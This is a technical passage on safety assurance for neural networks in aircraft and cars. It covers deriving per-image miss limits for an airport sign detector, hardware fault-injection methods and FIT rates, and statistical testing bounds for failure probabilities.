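The binomial model also gives every image the same miss probability, although the sign looks larger as the aircraft gets closer. This simplification is harmless because, if misses are independent and their average probability is fixed, differences between images make seven or more misses less likely.

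Pai accepts that the independence condition fails and gives two answers, one of which is that the requirements meet the target "by construction", even though the model treats the misses as random. This answer is circular for the per-image requirement, because deriving 0.1 per image from 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign assumes independence.

The other answer is that engineers use the binomial model only to set the requirements, which they must then verify on correlated images. This answer holds because the requirements include the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on unconfirmed signs. A system that meets this limit when tested on whole approaches meets the target regardless of how its misses cluster.

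But it also makes the per-image limit a much weaker test of safety. A network can meet the limit of 0.1 while the system fails 500 times as often as its target allows. A network that missed exactly 4 images in every approach would break the limit, with a miss rate of 0.33, yet the program would still confirm every sign. The limit cannot replace the check on whole approaches, but it is useful as a design goal or as a specification for a supplier, who may have to deliver the network before anyone has built the rest of the system.

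That check need not require more data than the image test. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs go unconfirmed, engineers need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. The Hoeffding calculation requires 26,393 independent images, each of which must come from a separate approach. At two signs per flight, either test takes thousands of flights. Engineers who have collected that many approaches may as well keep all 12 images from each and count the unconfirmed signs directly.

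Taking the 26,393 images from fewer approaches would weaken the test. At 12 images per approach, the set would cover about 2,200 approaches. If the network either succeeds on all the images from an approach or fails on all of them, the test has only about 2,200 independent results, and its tolerance grows from 0.012 to 0.042. A measured miss rate of 0.1 would then be compatible with a true rate of 0.142, which is above the maximum of 0.124.

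Salay and colleagues set limits for single images but derive them from dangerous sequences of perception errors. For each hazard, they define a driving scenario and the error sequences that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left may hit an oncoming vehicle that the network misses for several images in a row. They then divide the permitted rate of such sequences among the conditions that affect perception before setting limits for individual images.

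The same division would suit the airport system. If low sun affects 1% of approaches and the system fails to confirm 1% of signs in low sun, this condition alone contributes 10⁻⁴, half the target. An average over all images would hide that. Misses may still cluster within a condition, so this approach relies less on the assumption that misses are independent but still needs it.

### Two other ways of setting the figure

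Dmitriev and colleagues derived a more lenient requirement for the same system, with a miss probability of up to 0.19 per image and confirmation after 5 detections. Pai reports that they gave little justification for using a Poisson distribution and acknowledged that a binomial distribution would be more precise. A Poisson distribution has no upper limit on the number of events, but the network can miss at most 12 out of 12 images.

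With their values, the binomial formula gives a probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ for an unconfirmed sign. This is twice Pai's target, because he starts from the same allowance and halves it for two signs per flight. Choosing between a limit per flight and a limit per sign therefore matters as much here as choosing the distribution. Both analyses have the same weakness if misses cluster.

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a Politecnico di Torino thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, sets limits without deriving them from a fault tree. Its example is a network that predicts how the latitude and longitude of a helicopter approaching a runway will change over the next ten seconds. A prediction fails if its error exceeds a safety threshold, which can be at most about 0.2 nautical miles here. The share of predictions that fail is the exceedance rate.

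The thesis limits this rate to 10% if the worst effect of a misleading output is minor and 5% if it is major. Developers must also subtract a margin from the limit, because the rate in service may differ from the rate in testing. Dalla Corte calculates the margin from Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.0001. A margin of one percentage point would require about 49,500 independent observations and would lower the 5% limit to 4% in testing.

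Dalla Corte chose these percentages because they are ambitious but achievable, and says they are not safety objectives in themselves. Monitors, fallback functions and human oversight have to provide the rest of the protection. The 10% limit for minor failures only coincidentally matches the 0.1 that Pai derives, because Pai's value depends on the voting rule and the number of signs per flight, while the thesis applies the same percentage to every system of that severity.

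Converted to an hourly rate, such a percentage is far above the system safety target. If the helicopter network makes predictions at its sensors' sampling rate of five a second, it makes 18,000 an hour. An exceedance rate of 5% then means 900 bad predictions an hour, while a major failure condition is allowed to occur at most 10⁻⁵ times an hour.

As a possible future extension, Dalla Corte suggests counting a failure only after k bad predictions in a row, and estimates the failure rate as (N/k) · pᵏ per hour, where N is the number of predictions per hour and p is the probability that a prediction is bad. With p = 0.05 and k = 8, or 1.6 seconds of bad guidance, the rate is about 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The formula divides the hour into separate blocks of k predictions, so it misses runs that cross from one block to the next. Including those runs raises the rate to about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still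 well below the limit.

This result again assumes that errors are independent, which is even less realistic here than for the sign detector. Each prediction uses the last 60 sensor readings, so two successive predictions share 59 of them, and an error in one prediction will often last for eight. Dalla Corte acknowledges that the conversion rests on strong assumptions and calls for an analysis of correlated errors, which would be needed before the conversion could be relied on.

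### What the derivation leaves out

Because Pai sets no limits on false alarms, a network could meet all his requirements and still be a nuisance to the crew. If the network wrongly reports a sign in one image in ten, with errors independent between images, the program confirms a non-existent sign in 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ of 12-image runs. Ten minutes of taxiing contain 500 separate runs, so the crew would get a false alert on about one taxi in four. Lowering the threshold to 5 detections, which makes the limit on misses easier to meet, would raise this to about two false alerts per taxi.

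The earlier requirements from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics address false alarms by requiring a precision of at least 95%. Precision, the share of reported signs that are real, depends on how often signs appear as well as on the network, so it would be lower at an airport with fewer signs. The share of sign-free runs that end in a false alert would be easier to connect to a safety target.

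False alarms matter more when the system can brake by itself. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, treats braking for a non-existent pedestrian as a separate hazard. Such braking can be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The limit for an advisory alert therefore cannot apply to the aircraft's automatic braking function, which needs its own severity rating and fault tree.

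The derivation also assumes a working, correctly mounted camera, uncorrupted images and no objects that resemble a No Entry sign, so it does not cover cases such as dirt on the lens or an unusual reflection. Pai proposes to include such cases later by splitting the permitted error between abnormal and ordinary inputs. If abnormal inputs were allotted 0.03 of the permitted 0.124, only 0.094 would remain for ordinary images, and a network that misses 0.1 of the signs in ordinary images would no longer pass. Adding a robustness requirement would therefore tighten the existing one, unless the test set already contained abnormal inputs in realistic proportions.

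Finally, the operational profile may shift. If winter light raises the miss probability from 0.1 to 0.15, the binomial formula gives 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ for an unconfirmed sign, more than three times the target. Pai guards against this by limiting the claim to a period of stable conditions. Dalla Corte's thesis adds a separate limit for the conditions in which the network performs worst, such as dusk with poor visibility. This limit allows an exceedance rate of up to 15% for minor failures and 7.5% for major ones. A developer who cannot meet it must retrain the network or exclude those conditions from its permitted use. The looser limits assume that these conditions are rare, so an operator who often flies at dusk would need a stricter one.

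## Measuring misclassifications caused by hardware faults

The fault tree for the airport braking system has an entry for random hardware failures next to the one for missed signs. To fill it in, engineers need to know how often faults occur in the chip and what share of them change the network's output. The fault rate depends on the chip's technology and surroundings. Engineers usually measure the share that change the output by fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a value or a circuit, run the network and compare the result with a fault-free run on the same input. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hardware Reliability Assessment Methods* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri et al., 2023) sorts the published methods into fault injection, analytical calculation and hybrids of the two, and finds that most studies use injection.

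### Choosing the faults

An injection campaign starts from a fault model, which describes the faults to imitate. A transient fault flips a bit, which stays wrong until the chip overwrites it. A permanent fault, or stuck-at fault, holds a bit at 0 or 1 regardless of what the chip writes to it. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) explains that transient faults at ground level come from cosmic neutrons and from alpha particles emitted by radioactive impurities in the chip's materials. One particle can flip one or more bits, but software studies commonly allow only one flipped bit per run.

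The next choice is the level at which to inject.

| Level | What the engineer corrupts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A parameter or intermediate result in the program that runs the network | Ignores how the chip carries out the computation |
| Instruction | The registers and results of single machine instructions | Reaches only the hardware that instructions use |
| Circuit simulation | Registers or logic gates in a model of the chip | Slow, and requires the chip's design |
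| Particle beam | The real chip, under intense radiation | Costly, and the engineer cannot choose which bit flips |

Researchers have usually stayed with software injection because circuit simulation is slow. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) simulated a complete chip containing an 8-by-8 array of multipliers, and the first layer of one image classifier took 76 minutes to run. Their tool simulates only the array, and during injection it simulates only the block of the calculation that the fault hits. Ordinary software does the rest. This took 6% longer on average than injecting in software alone, so speed is no longer a good reason to avoid circuit-level injection for this kind of chip.

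Engineers must also choose where in the hardware to introduce faults. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the arithmetic units of an accelerator (a chip specialised for running networks) from its buffers, the small memories that hold values for reuse. The chip reads a corrupted value in an arithmetic unit once, but it may read one in a buffer many times and spread the error to many results.

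The position of the bit matters just as much. The standard 32-bit floating-point format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set the size of the number, and 23 bits for its digits. Flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸, which will probably overwhelm every other value in the layer. But flipping the same bit in 2.0 gives exactly zero, which the network may well tolerate. The harm therefore depends on the stored value as well as on the bit. Number formats with a smaller range limit how large an error can be. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit formats and found that the rate of silent data corruption was 260 times as high in the one with the wider range.

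### Choosing the images and the definition of harm

The fault-free run supplies the reference output, so nobody has to label the images, but their selection still matters. If two labels are nearly tied on an image, a small disturbance can change the network's answer, whereas a clear image can tolerate a larger error. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) gives some support for this. The same small network had a probability of a critical fault more than ten times as high on colour photographs (70.8% accuracy) as on handwritten digits (98.6% accuracy). The injection images should therefore come from the operational profile, like the images for a pmi. Injecting many faults does not make up for using few images. Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million faults but used only 640 images.

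The last choice is what to count as harm, which researchers define in many ways. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues on their accelerator study, uses several measures. A top-1 change means the fault altered the network's top-ranked label. A top-5 change means the new top-ranked label was not among the five best in the fault-free run. The retrospective also counts changes of more than 10% or 20% in the top-ranked label's score. Other researchers report the drop in accuracy.

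A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. An engineer runs a network on 10,000 different images and injects one fault into each run. Without faults, the network labels 8,000 of the images correctly. The faults change the top label in 100 runs: 60 go from right to wrong, 15 from wrong to right and 25 from one wrong label to another. In 40 of these 100 runs, the new label is outside the network's top five without the fault.

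| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 change | 100 / 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Top-5 change | 40 / 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Right label turned wrong | 60 / 10,000 | 0.6% |
| The same, among images the network had right | 60 / 8,000 | 0.75% |
| Drop in accuracy | (60 − 15) / 10,000 | 0.45 percentage points |
| Drop relative to the original accuracy | 0.45 / 80 | 0.56% |

The faults are the same in every row. The third row is the most natural fault-induced misclassification rate for a safety case, because it counts the new mistakes and can be used directly to calculate a failure rate. The drop in accuracy is a poor substitute because faults that correct a mistake cancel out faults that cause one, so the drop can be zero even if faults change many labels.

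For networks that choose among 1,000 labels, Li and colleagues found little difference between their measures, because faults that changed the first choice mostly replaced it with a label from outside the top five. This result would not carry over to a network with ten labels, where half of all labels are in the top five.

Some studies inject many faults at once. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) corrupts each value in a layer independently with a set probability and reports the accuracy that remains. *MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) flips a set fraction of all the bits that store a network's parameters. In its tests, the classification errors of the network VGG16 rose sharply at one flip per million bits. VGG16 has about 138 million parameters, so at 16 bits each that is about 2,200 simultaneous flips, which radiation at ground level does not cause. Such experiments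 suit memory that runs at a very low voltage and makes frequent errors, but they cannot measure the share of single faults that cause harm.

Huang and colleagues say the field has no standard metrics for injecting errors or for evaluating the network afterwards, so different tools can give different results. In many tools, it is also unclear how a network's parameters are converted to a shorter number format, which affects the outcome. The amount of internal disruption is not a good guide to how much accuracy the network loses. When Huang and colleagues flipped one bit in the first layer of a smaller network, nearly every value in the last layers changed, yet accuracy stayed at 76.49% for flips in intermediate results and fell only to 76.34% for flips in parameters.

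Networks that do more than pick a label need their own definitions of misclassification. *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception* (Munir, 2026) studies a driving network that detects objects and marks out lanes and drivable road. Munir combines several measures, such as how far a marked area shifts and how many detections disappear, into a rule for whether the output is still usable. Lane lines were the output most sensitive to faults, and the scores of detected objects were less affected, so a campaign that checked only those scores would have missed much of the damage.

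### Vulnerability factors and the gap between software and circuit

Engineers summarise a fault-injection campaign with a vulnerability factor, the share of faults in one part of the system that lead to a harmful output. The architectural vulnerability factor covers faults in a hardware component, such as a group of registers, and the program vulnerability factor covers corrupted values in the software. *Thales* (2022) proposes a related measure, the network's accuracy given that a fault has occurred.

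It is tempting to use the software figure in place of the hardware figure, because it is easier to get. Tonetto and colleagues measured both for ten image classifiers, counting any change in the first choice of label as harmful. These are four of them:

| Network | Software injection | Circuit-level injection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
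| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| Mean of all ten | 2.98% | 0.55% | 5.4 |

Software injection overestimated the harm for every network, and the factor varied between networks, so an engineer could not correct the results by dividing by a constant. It also changed the ranking. DeiT-T looked almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 under software injection, but it was slightly less vulnerable at the circuit level.

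Much of the gap comes from masking inside the chip. If a flipped register holds a number that the chip then multiplies by zero, the error vanishes before any software value changes. A software experiment misses this masking because it starts with a value that is already wrong. But one flip in a circuit can also corrupt many values. In the array that Tonetto and colleagues studied, a wrong control bit near the top of a column disturbs every multiplier below it, a pattern that a program flipping bits in stored numbers never produces.

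Software injection can underestimate the effects of permanent faults, so an assessor cannot assume its results are cautious. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues, 2024) compared injection methods on three small classifiers running on a graphics processor. Corrupting parameters in software changed the network's prediction for at most 10% of faults, while injecting stuck-at faults at the instruction level changed it for up to 31%. In one case, 47.5% of the instruction-level faults made the program crash or hang, which never happened with software injection. Part of the difference comes from the faults themselves, since a stuck register does damage every time the program uses it, while the software test altered a single bit of one parameter.

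The level at which faults are injected can also mislead an engineer choosing protection. Esposito and colleagues tested three techniques that keep a network's intermediate values within a normal range. On one network, the techniques made almost no difference under software injection, but two of them increased the share of harmful faults under instruction-level injection. One of the two was Ranger, which Li and colleagues credit with improving resilience to transient faults by a factor of 3 to 50 across eight networks. Both findings may be right because they concern different faults, but a developer who cited only the favourable one would overstate the protection.

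Single-bit flips also look less realistic for errors that start in a chip's logic. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million simulator hours of gate-level fault injection into a production-class graphics processor and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Other faults turned values into zeros, infinities or invalid numbers. Munir disturbed parameters in several patterns and found that errors along a row, or in a spreading "shattered glass" shape, did much more harm than an error at a single point.

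Software injection is better justified for memory, because a flipped cell in the memory that holds the parameters flips a bit in a parameter directly, with no logic in between to mask or multiply the error. Tonetto and colleagues accept simpler models for storage, but not for the array's registers and control signals. Huang and colleagues compared their software tool with a more detailed simulation of an accelerator and found similar trends, with the top exponent bits causing most of the errors in both. It would be sensible to use software injection for large memories and circuit-level injection for the logic.

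### How many injections a campaign needs

Even a small network has too many possible faults to try them all on every image. Statistical fault injection tries a random sample instead. If there are N possible faults, the usual formula for the sample size is:

n = N / (1 + e² · (N − 1) / (t² · p · (1 − p)))

Here e is the margin of error, t is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the expected share of harmful faults. Nobody knows p in advance, so engineers commonly set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. With a margin of one percentage point and a very large N, the formula gives 9,604 injections. Munir accepts a margin of five points and needs 385 out of 204,000 possible configurations for each pattern. This sample is large enough to show that one pattern is much more harmful than another, but far too small to estimate a failure rate.

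A margin of one percentage point is narrow if half of all faults are harmful, but wide if the true share is 0.1%, because the plan then ensures only that the result will lie between zero and 1.1%. The data give a narrower range. At a true share of 0.1%, an engineer should see about 10 harmful faults in 9,604 independent injections, and the exact 95% interval for 10 is 0.05% to 0.19%. The upper end is still almost four times the lower. Estimating the share to within a tenth of its value would take about 384,000 injections.

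Li and colleagues had the same difficulty. They injected 3,000 faults into each hardware component, which gave error bars of 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points. One of the shares they report is 0.28%, which is smaller than the largest error bar.

Engineers often want a separate result for every layer and bit position so they know what to protect. A network with ten layers and 32-bit values has 320 such pairs, and 9,604 injections for each pair comes to about 3.1 million. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by using the fact that the same bit flip affects different values differently, as with 0.5 and 2.0.

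TreeFI first records how often each value occurs in a layer during normal operation. For each bit position, it then divides the range of values into intervals within which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. A regression tree, a simple learning method that looks for good places to split a range, chooses the boundaries. The tool gives each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, based only on the size of the change, and makes the number of injections proportional to

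W · √(r · (1 − r))

where W is the share of values that fall in the interval. The square root is largest at r = 0.5, so the injections go mostly to common intervals where the outcome is hard to guess. If a flip is almost certain to be harmless or almost certain to be harmful, a few trials are enough to confirm it.

For example, suppose that 70% of a layer's values have a risk score of 0.01, 20% have a score of 0.5 and 10% have a score of 0.99. Out of 1,000 injections, these three intervals get about 388, 557 and 55 respectively. If the measured shares of harmful flips are then 0%, 40% and 100%, the overall estimate is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 18%. Weighting each interval by its share of values, W, corrects for the uneven sampling, so a poor risk score does not by itself bias the result. But a poor score can leave an important interval with too few trials and make the estimate less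 precise than planned.

Bires and colleagues compared TreeFI with an exhaustive fault-injection campaign on the intermediate results of ResNet8, a classifier small enough to make such a campaign feasible. The exhaustive campaign used 5,000 images. TreeFI's estimates were within the target margin of one percentage point of its results, and both methods found the same bits and layers to be vulnerable.

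| Method | Injections | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 9,437,184 | Not given |
| Iterative sampling | 979,021 | 9 h 35 min |
| Earlier one-shot sampling | 740,354 | 7 h 13 min |
| TreeFI | 34,934 | 28 min |

The largest saving over the earlier one-shot method was a factor of 72.1, for a larger transformer network. The average saving was a factor of 44.9 for faults in intermediate results and 11.2 for faults in parameters. These savings depend on the settings. Of the 88 combinations of settings tested on ResNet8, 28 missed the error target, mostly because they concentrated the injections too heavily on a few intervals. The recommended setting is well within the range that met the target. An exhaustive check was infeasible for the larger networks, so the evidence there is agreement with older sampling methods, in one case on only the three layers that the older method finished.

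A margin of one point for each layer and bit is still coarse if harmful faults are rare. A safety engineer might do better to use the injections TreeFI saves to narrow the margin. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of injections, so running TreeFI with the 740,354 injections that the earlier method used on ResNet8 should reduce it to about 0.2 points.

Bires and colleagues say that they did not set out to test whether single-bit faults are realistic, and that multi-bit and correlated errors are outside their scope. The exhaustive campaign also flips single bits, so it confirms that TreeFI samples single-bit faults accurately, but a real chip may produce a different set of faults.

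### Calculating the harm instead of injecting faults

Another way to save time is to work out in advance how large an error each part of the network can tolerate. *DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) does this for each neuron, a unit that calculates one intermediate result. It finds the range of errors in the neuron's output that would change the network's label, then uses that range to identify harmful bit flips without running the network again for each one.

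A neuron might output 2.0 on an image where any error between −50 and +80 in that output leaves the label unchanged. In the 32-bit format, flipping the sign bit gives −2, an error of −4, and flipping the top exponent bit gives 0, so both flips are harmless. Flipping each of the next four exponent bits in turn gives about 4 × 10¹⁹, about 9 × 10⁹, 131,072 and 512, with errors far above +80. The remaining three exponent bits give 32, 8 and 4, and flipping a digit bit adds at most 1, so these flips are harmless too. So 4 of the 32 possible flips are harmful, and the neuron's vulnerability factor on this image is 12.5%. Averaging over images and neurons gives the factor for a layer.

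A later version, *DeepVigor+* (2024), combines such calculations with some simulation. It estimates vulnerability factors with an error of less than 1% and runs 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer simulations than statistical injection, a reduction of the same order as TreeFI's. Designers can also use the ranges to build a check that rejects any value outside them. But a range describes an error in one neuron at a time. If a fault corrupts a whole row of results, the errors may be tolerable individually but not together, so the method shares the weakness of single-bit injection.

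### From a share of faults to FIT

The failure rate is again memory size times raw fault rate times the share of harmful faults. The following numbers are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic. An accelerator holds 200 megabits of parameters and intermediate results, each megabit suffers 100 FIT of bit flips, and 0.1% of the flips cause a misclassification:

200 × 100 × 0.001 = 20 FIT

Before any error correction, this rate is twice the 10 FIT that ASIL D, the strictest automotive level, allows. The real shortfall is larger because the 10 FIT must cover the whole safety function, including the camera, the rest of the computer and the brakes. Considering only the main chip, Li and colleagues argued in 2017 that the accelerator's allowance should be well below 10 FIT because it takes up a fraction of the chip's area.

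All three inputs are uncertain, and the raw fault rate may be the most uncertain. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* uses 20.49 FIT per megabit for 16-nanometre chips, which would lower the example to 4 FIT. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a probability of 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ that a bit flips in one nanosecond, or about 4,800 FIT per megabit, which would raise the example to 960 FIT. They also cite a 10% chance of at least one flip a month in a network with 10 million parameters, but at their per-bit rate the chance would be about 67% for 32-bit parameters. The figures may belong to different kinds of memory. An assessor should therefore ask for a rate measured on the chip to be used, at its operating altitude.

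The margin of error on the share of harmful faults also carries over proportionally to the failure rate. Finding 10 harmful faults in 9,604 injections gives an interval of 0.05% to 0.19%, which becomes 10 to 38 FIT. If the engineer used only the planned margin of one percentage point, the result could be anything up to 220 FIT.

How long a fault lasts matters more than either, and the simple multiplication doesn't show this. A flipped parameter stays wrong until the chip reloads it from an uncorrupted copy. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* therefore includes the number of executions between reloads in its formula and sets it to 3,600 for designs that keep data on the chip. If each execution processes one image, this would be two minutes for a camera taking 30 images a second.

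The assumed share of 0.1% could then mean two things. If one flip in a thousand makes the network misclassify every image and the rest do nothing, 20 FIT is right. If every flip instead makes it misclassify one image in a thousand, independently, the rate would be about 14,600 FIT, because a flip can strike at any point between two reloads and on average about 73% of flips would cause at least one misclassification before the next reload. Real networks are presumably in between. To find out where, engineers have to run each corrupted parameter on many images and record the distribution of errors as well as the average.

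The effect of one misclassified image depends on the system around the network. In the airport braking system, a transient fault in an intermediate result causes one image to be misclassified, and the vote over 12 images will almost always correct the error, but a flipped parameter can cause all 12 to be misclassified. A campaign that averages the two kinds of fault together would therefore overstate the danger of transient faults to that system and understate the danger of flipped parameters.

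Common error-correcting codes repair any single flipped bit in a stored word. If a code repairs 99% of flips, the failure rate in the example falls from 20 FIT to 0.2 FIT. The remaining 1% are mostly multiple flips in one word, and for these the 0.1% share of flips that cause misclassification, which comes from single-bit injection, may be too low. Memory codes also don't protect the arithmetic units, and Li and colleagues warn that these units limit reliability once the memories are protected.

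In a 2017 study, Li and colleagues injected faults into four image classifiers on simulated accelerators and found that an unprotected design could exceed 10 FIT by orders of magnitude. Some of its buffers raised the total rate more than a hundredfold. These results contradicted a common belief that networks were largely immune to hardware faults because they tolerate small disturbances. Strengthening only the most sensitive storage elements in the arithmetic units could cut those units' failure rate by a factor of 100 while adding about 20% to their area. The study's absolute rates are mainly of historical interest because its networks are now old and its 65-nanometre design was scaled to 16 nanometres by calculation.

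Li and colleagues also proposed a software check that needs little computation. Before deployment, engineers record the normal range of values in each layer and widen it by 10%. In service, any value outside the range raises an alarm. The check caught 92.5% of harmful faults on average, which would reduce the example's 20 FIT of silent errors to 1.5. The other 18.5 FIT would become alarms, and the system needs a safe response to them, such as running the image again.

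A network's FIT figure also goes out of date when the developer retrains the network, even on the same chip. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, replacing a three-layer network with a different design for the same digit-recognition task made critical faults ten times rarer on the same accelerator. A supplier can therefore state a raw fault rate for a chip, but not a misclassification rate that holds for every network run on it.

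### Errors that fault injection cannot find

All these methods treat the fault-free output as correct. In experiments by Li and colleagues, one fault made a network label a truck as a bird, and they counted it as a failure. If the network had made the same mistake on fault-free hardware, a fault that left the label unchanged would have counted as harmless. A top-1 measure would even count a fault that corrected the label as a failure.

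As an extreme example, a program that ignores the camera and always answers "bird" has hardly any values for a fault to corrupt, so its fault-induced misclassification rate and its rate in FIT would both be close to zero. It would still misclassify every truck, and no number of fault injections would reveal this. To find errors that occur on hardware without faults, engineers have to compare the network's answers with the correct ones, using labelled test images or records of its operation.

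## Estimating the failure rate from tests and operating records

A labelled test gives a failure probability only if its inputs are a random sample from the operational profile. Engineers also test networks on hand-picked difficult cases, which is a good way to find errors. But they can't convert a 5% failure rate on those cases into a rate in service without knowing how often such cases come up.

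### Sampling from the operational profile

For the airport sign detector, each demand is one approach to a No Entry sign. Testers could list every approach that a fleet of camera-equipped aircraft recorded in a year, pick 15,000 at random and run the finished system on those recordings. Low sun, rain and worn signs would appear about as often as in service, and nobody would have to list these conditions in advance. Without such recordings, testers have to estimate how common each condition is and collect images in those proportions, and any mistake in the proportions carries over into the estimated failure rate.

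Operating records can sometimes also supply the correct answers, which eases the oracle problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor in a driverless car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, the recording usually shows whether that was safe. If it intervenes, the car brakes, and analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. The count of unnecessary interventions is therefore only as accurate as the simulation. In their illustrative log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. The estimated failure probability is the share of wrong decisions, 4/50,000 or 8 × 10⁻⁵.

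### The zero-failure rule

An estimate alone cannot support a safety claim, because a test of only ten demands with no failures would give an estimate of zero. Engineers therefore calculate an upper bound, as in the earlier example of a shutdown system that passed 300 demands. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, they need n independent demands, enough that a system at p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

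(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For the sign detector's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the formula gives 14,977 demands. A failure rate is measured over hours instead of demands, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about 3 billion failure-free hours.

The rule protects against accepting a bad system, but it also rejects many good ones. A system with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, four times better than the limit, has less than an even chance of getting through 15,000 demands without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer to the developer and gives the same 95% confidence:

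| Failures allowed | Demands needed for 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Chance that a system four times better passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 79% |
| 4 | 45,800 | 92% |

The tester has to choose the row before the test starts, because starting with the first row and moving down one after each failure gives a bad system several chances to pass. By the same calculation, four failures in 50,000 decisions would support a bound of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the driverless car's monitor, if the assessor had fixed the length of the log in advance.

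These numbers assume a fixed network, a stable operational profile and independent demands. Consecutive video images are not independent, so a whole approach counts as one demand.

### Why testing cannot reach the strictest limits

In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software for the most critical aircraft functions. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait about 114 years for one failure, which is too few for a precise estimate.

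They also considered whether engineers could predict a program's reliability from how much it improved during debugging. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that debugging slows down like this because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and improves the program less.

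Redundancy does not avoid the problem either. Suppose three separately written programs vote, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs, or about 10⁻⁸ times an hour at one input a second. But engineers would have to prove that the failures are independent, which would take as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Networks trained on the same images would probably do no better.

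Butler and Finelli identify one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If such a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are equivalent to 10¹⁰ hours of service. A chip can also process stored images much faster than a camera takes them, but for networks the obstacle is collecting and labelling the images. To show a limit of 10⁻⁸ errors per hour at 30 images a second, testers need about 3.2 × 10¹³ images. At 0.3 milliseconds per image, a thousand accelerators could process these in under four months. But a camera would take 300 million hours to record them, and at ten seconds per label, people would need about ten million years of uninterrupted work to label them.

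Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by a different argument. An observer who has no earlier knowledge of a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it this chance of surviving another t hours:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only one chance in a thousand of lasting a million. The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is arguably not unreasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. That fleet would fly about 100 million hours, so even its entire service life without a failure would only support a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

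Testing can support more modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that assessors should never assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Showing a probability of 10⁻⁴ would take 30,000 failure-free demands. Daniels and Tudor point out that even IEC 61508 describes ultra-high reliability as hard to demonstrate by statistical testing. Ashmore thinks quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

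### Combining tests with earlier evidence

An assessor who already has good reasons to trust a system should need less testing. In Bayesian inference, the assessor describes this trust with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure probability, and then updates it with the test results. Here, 95% confidence means that the assessor gives the claim a 95% probability of being true. In the zero-failure rule, it means that a system whose failure probability is exactly at the claimed limit would fail the test 95% of the time.

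A complete prior assigns a probability to every range of possible failure probabilities between 0 and 1, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. If the test produces few or no failures, the unsupported details can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs and calculates with the least favourable prior consistent with them.

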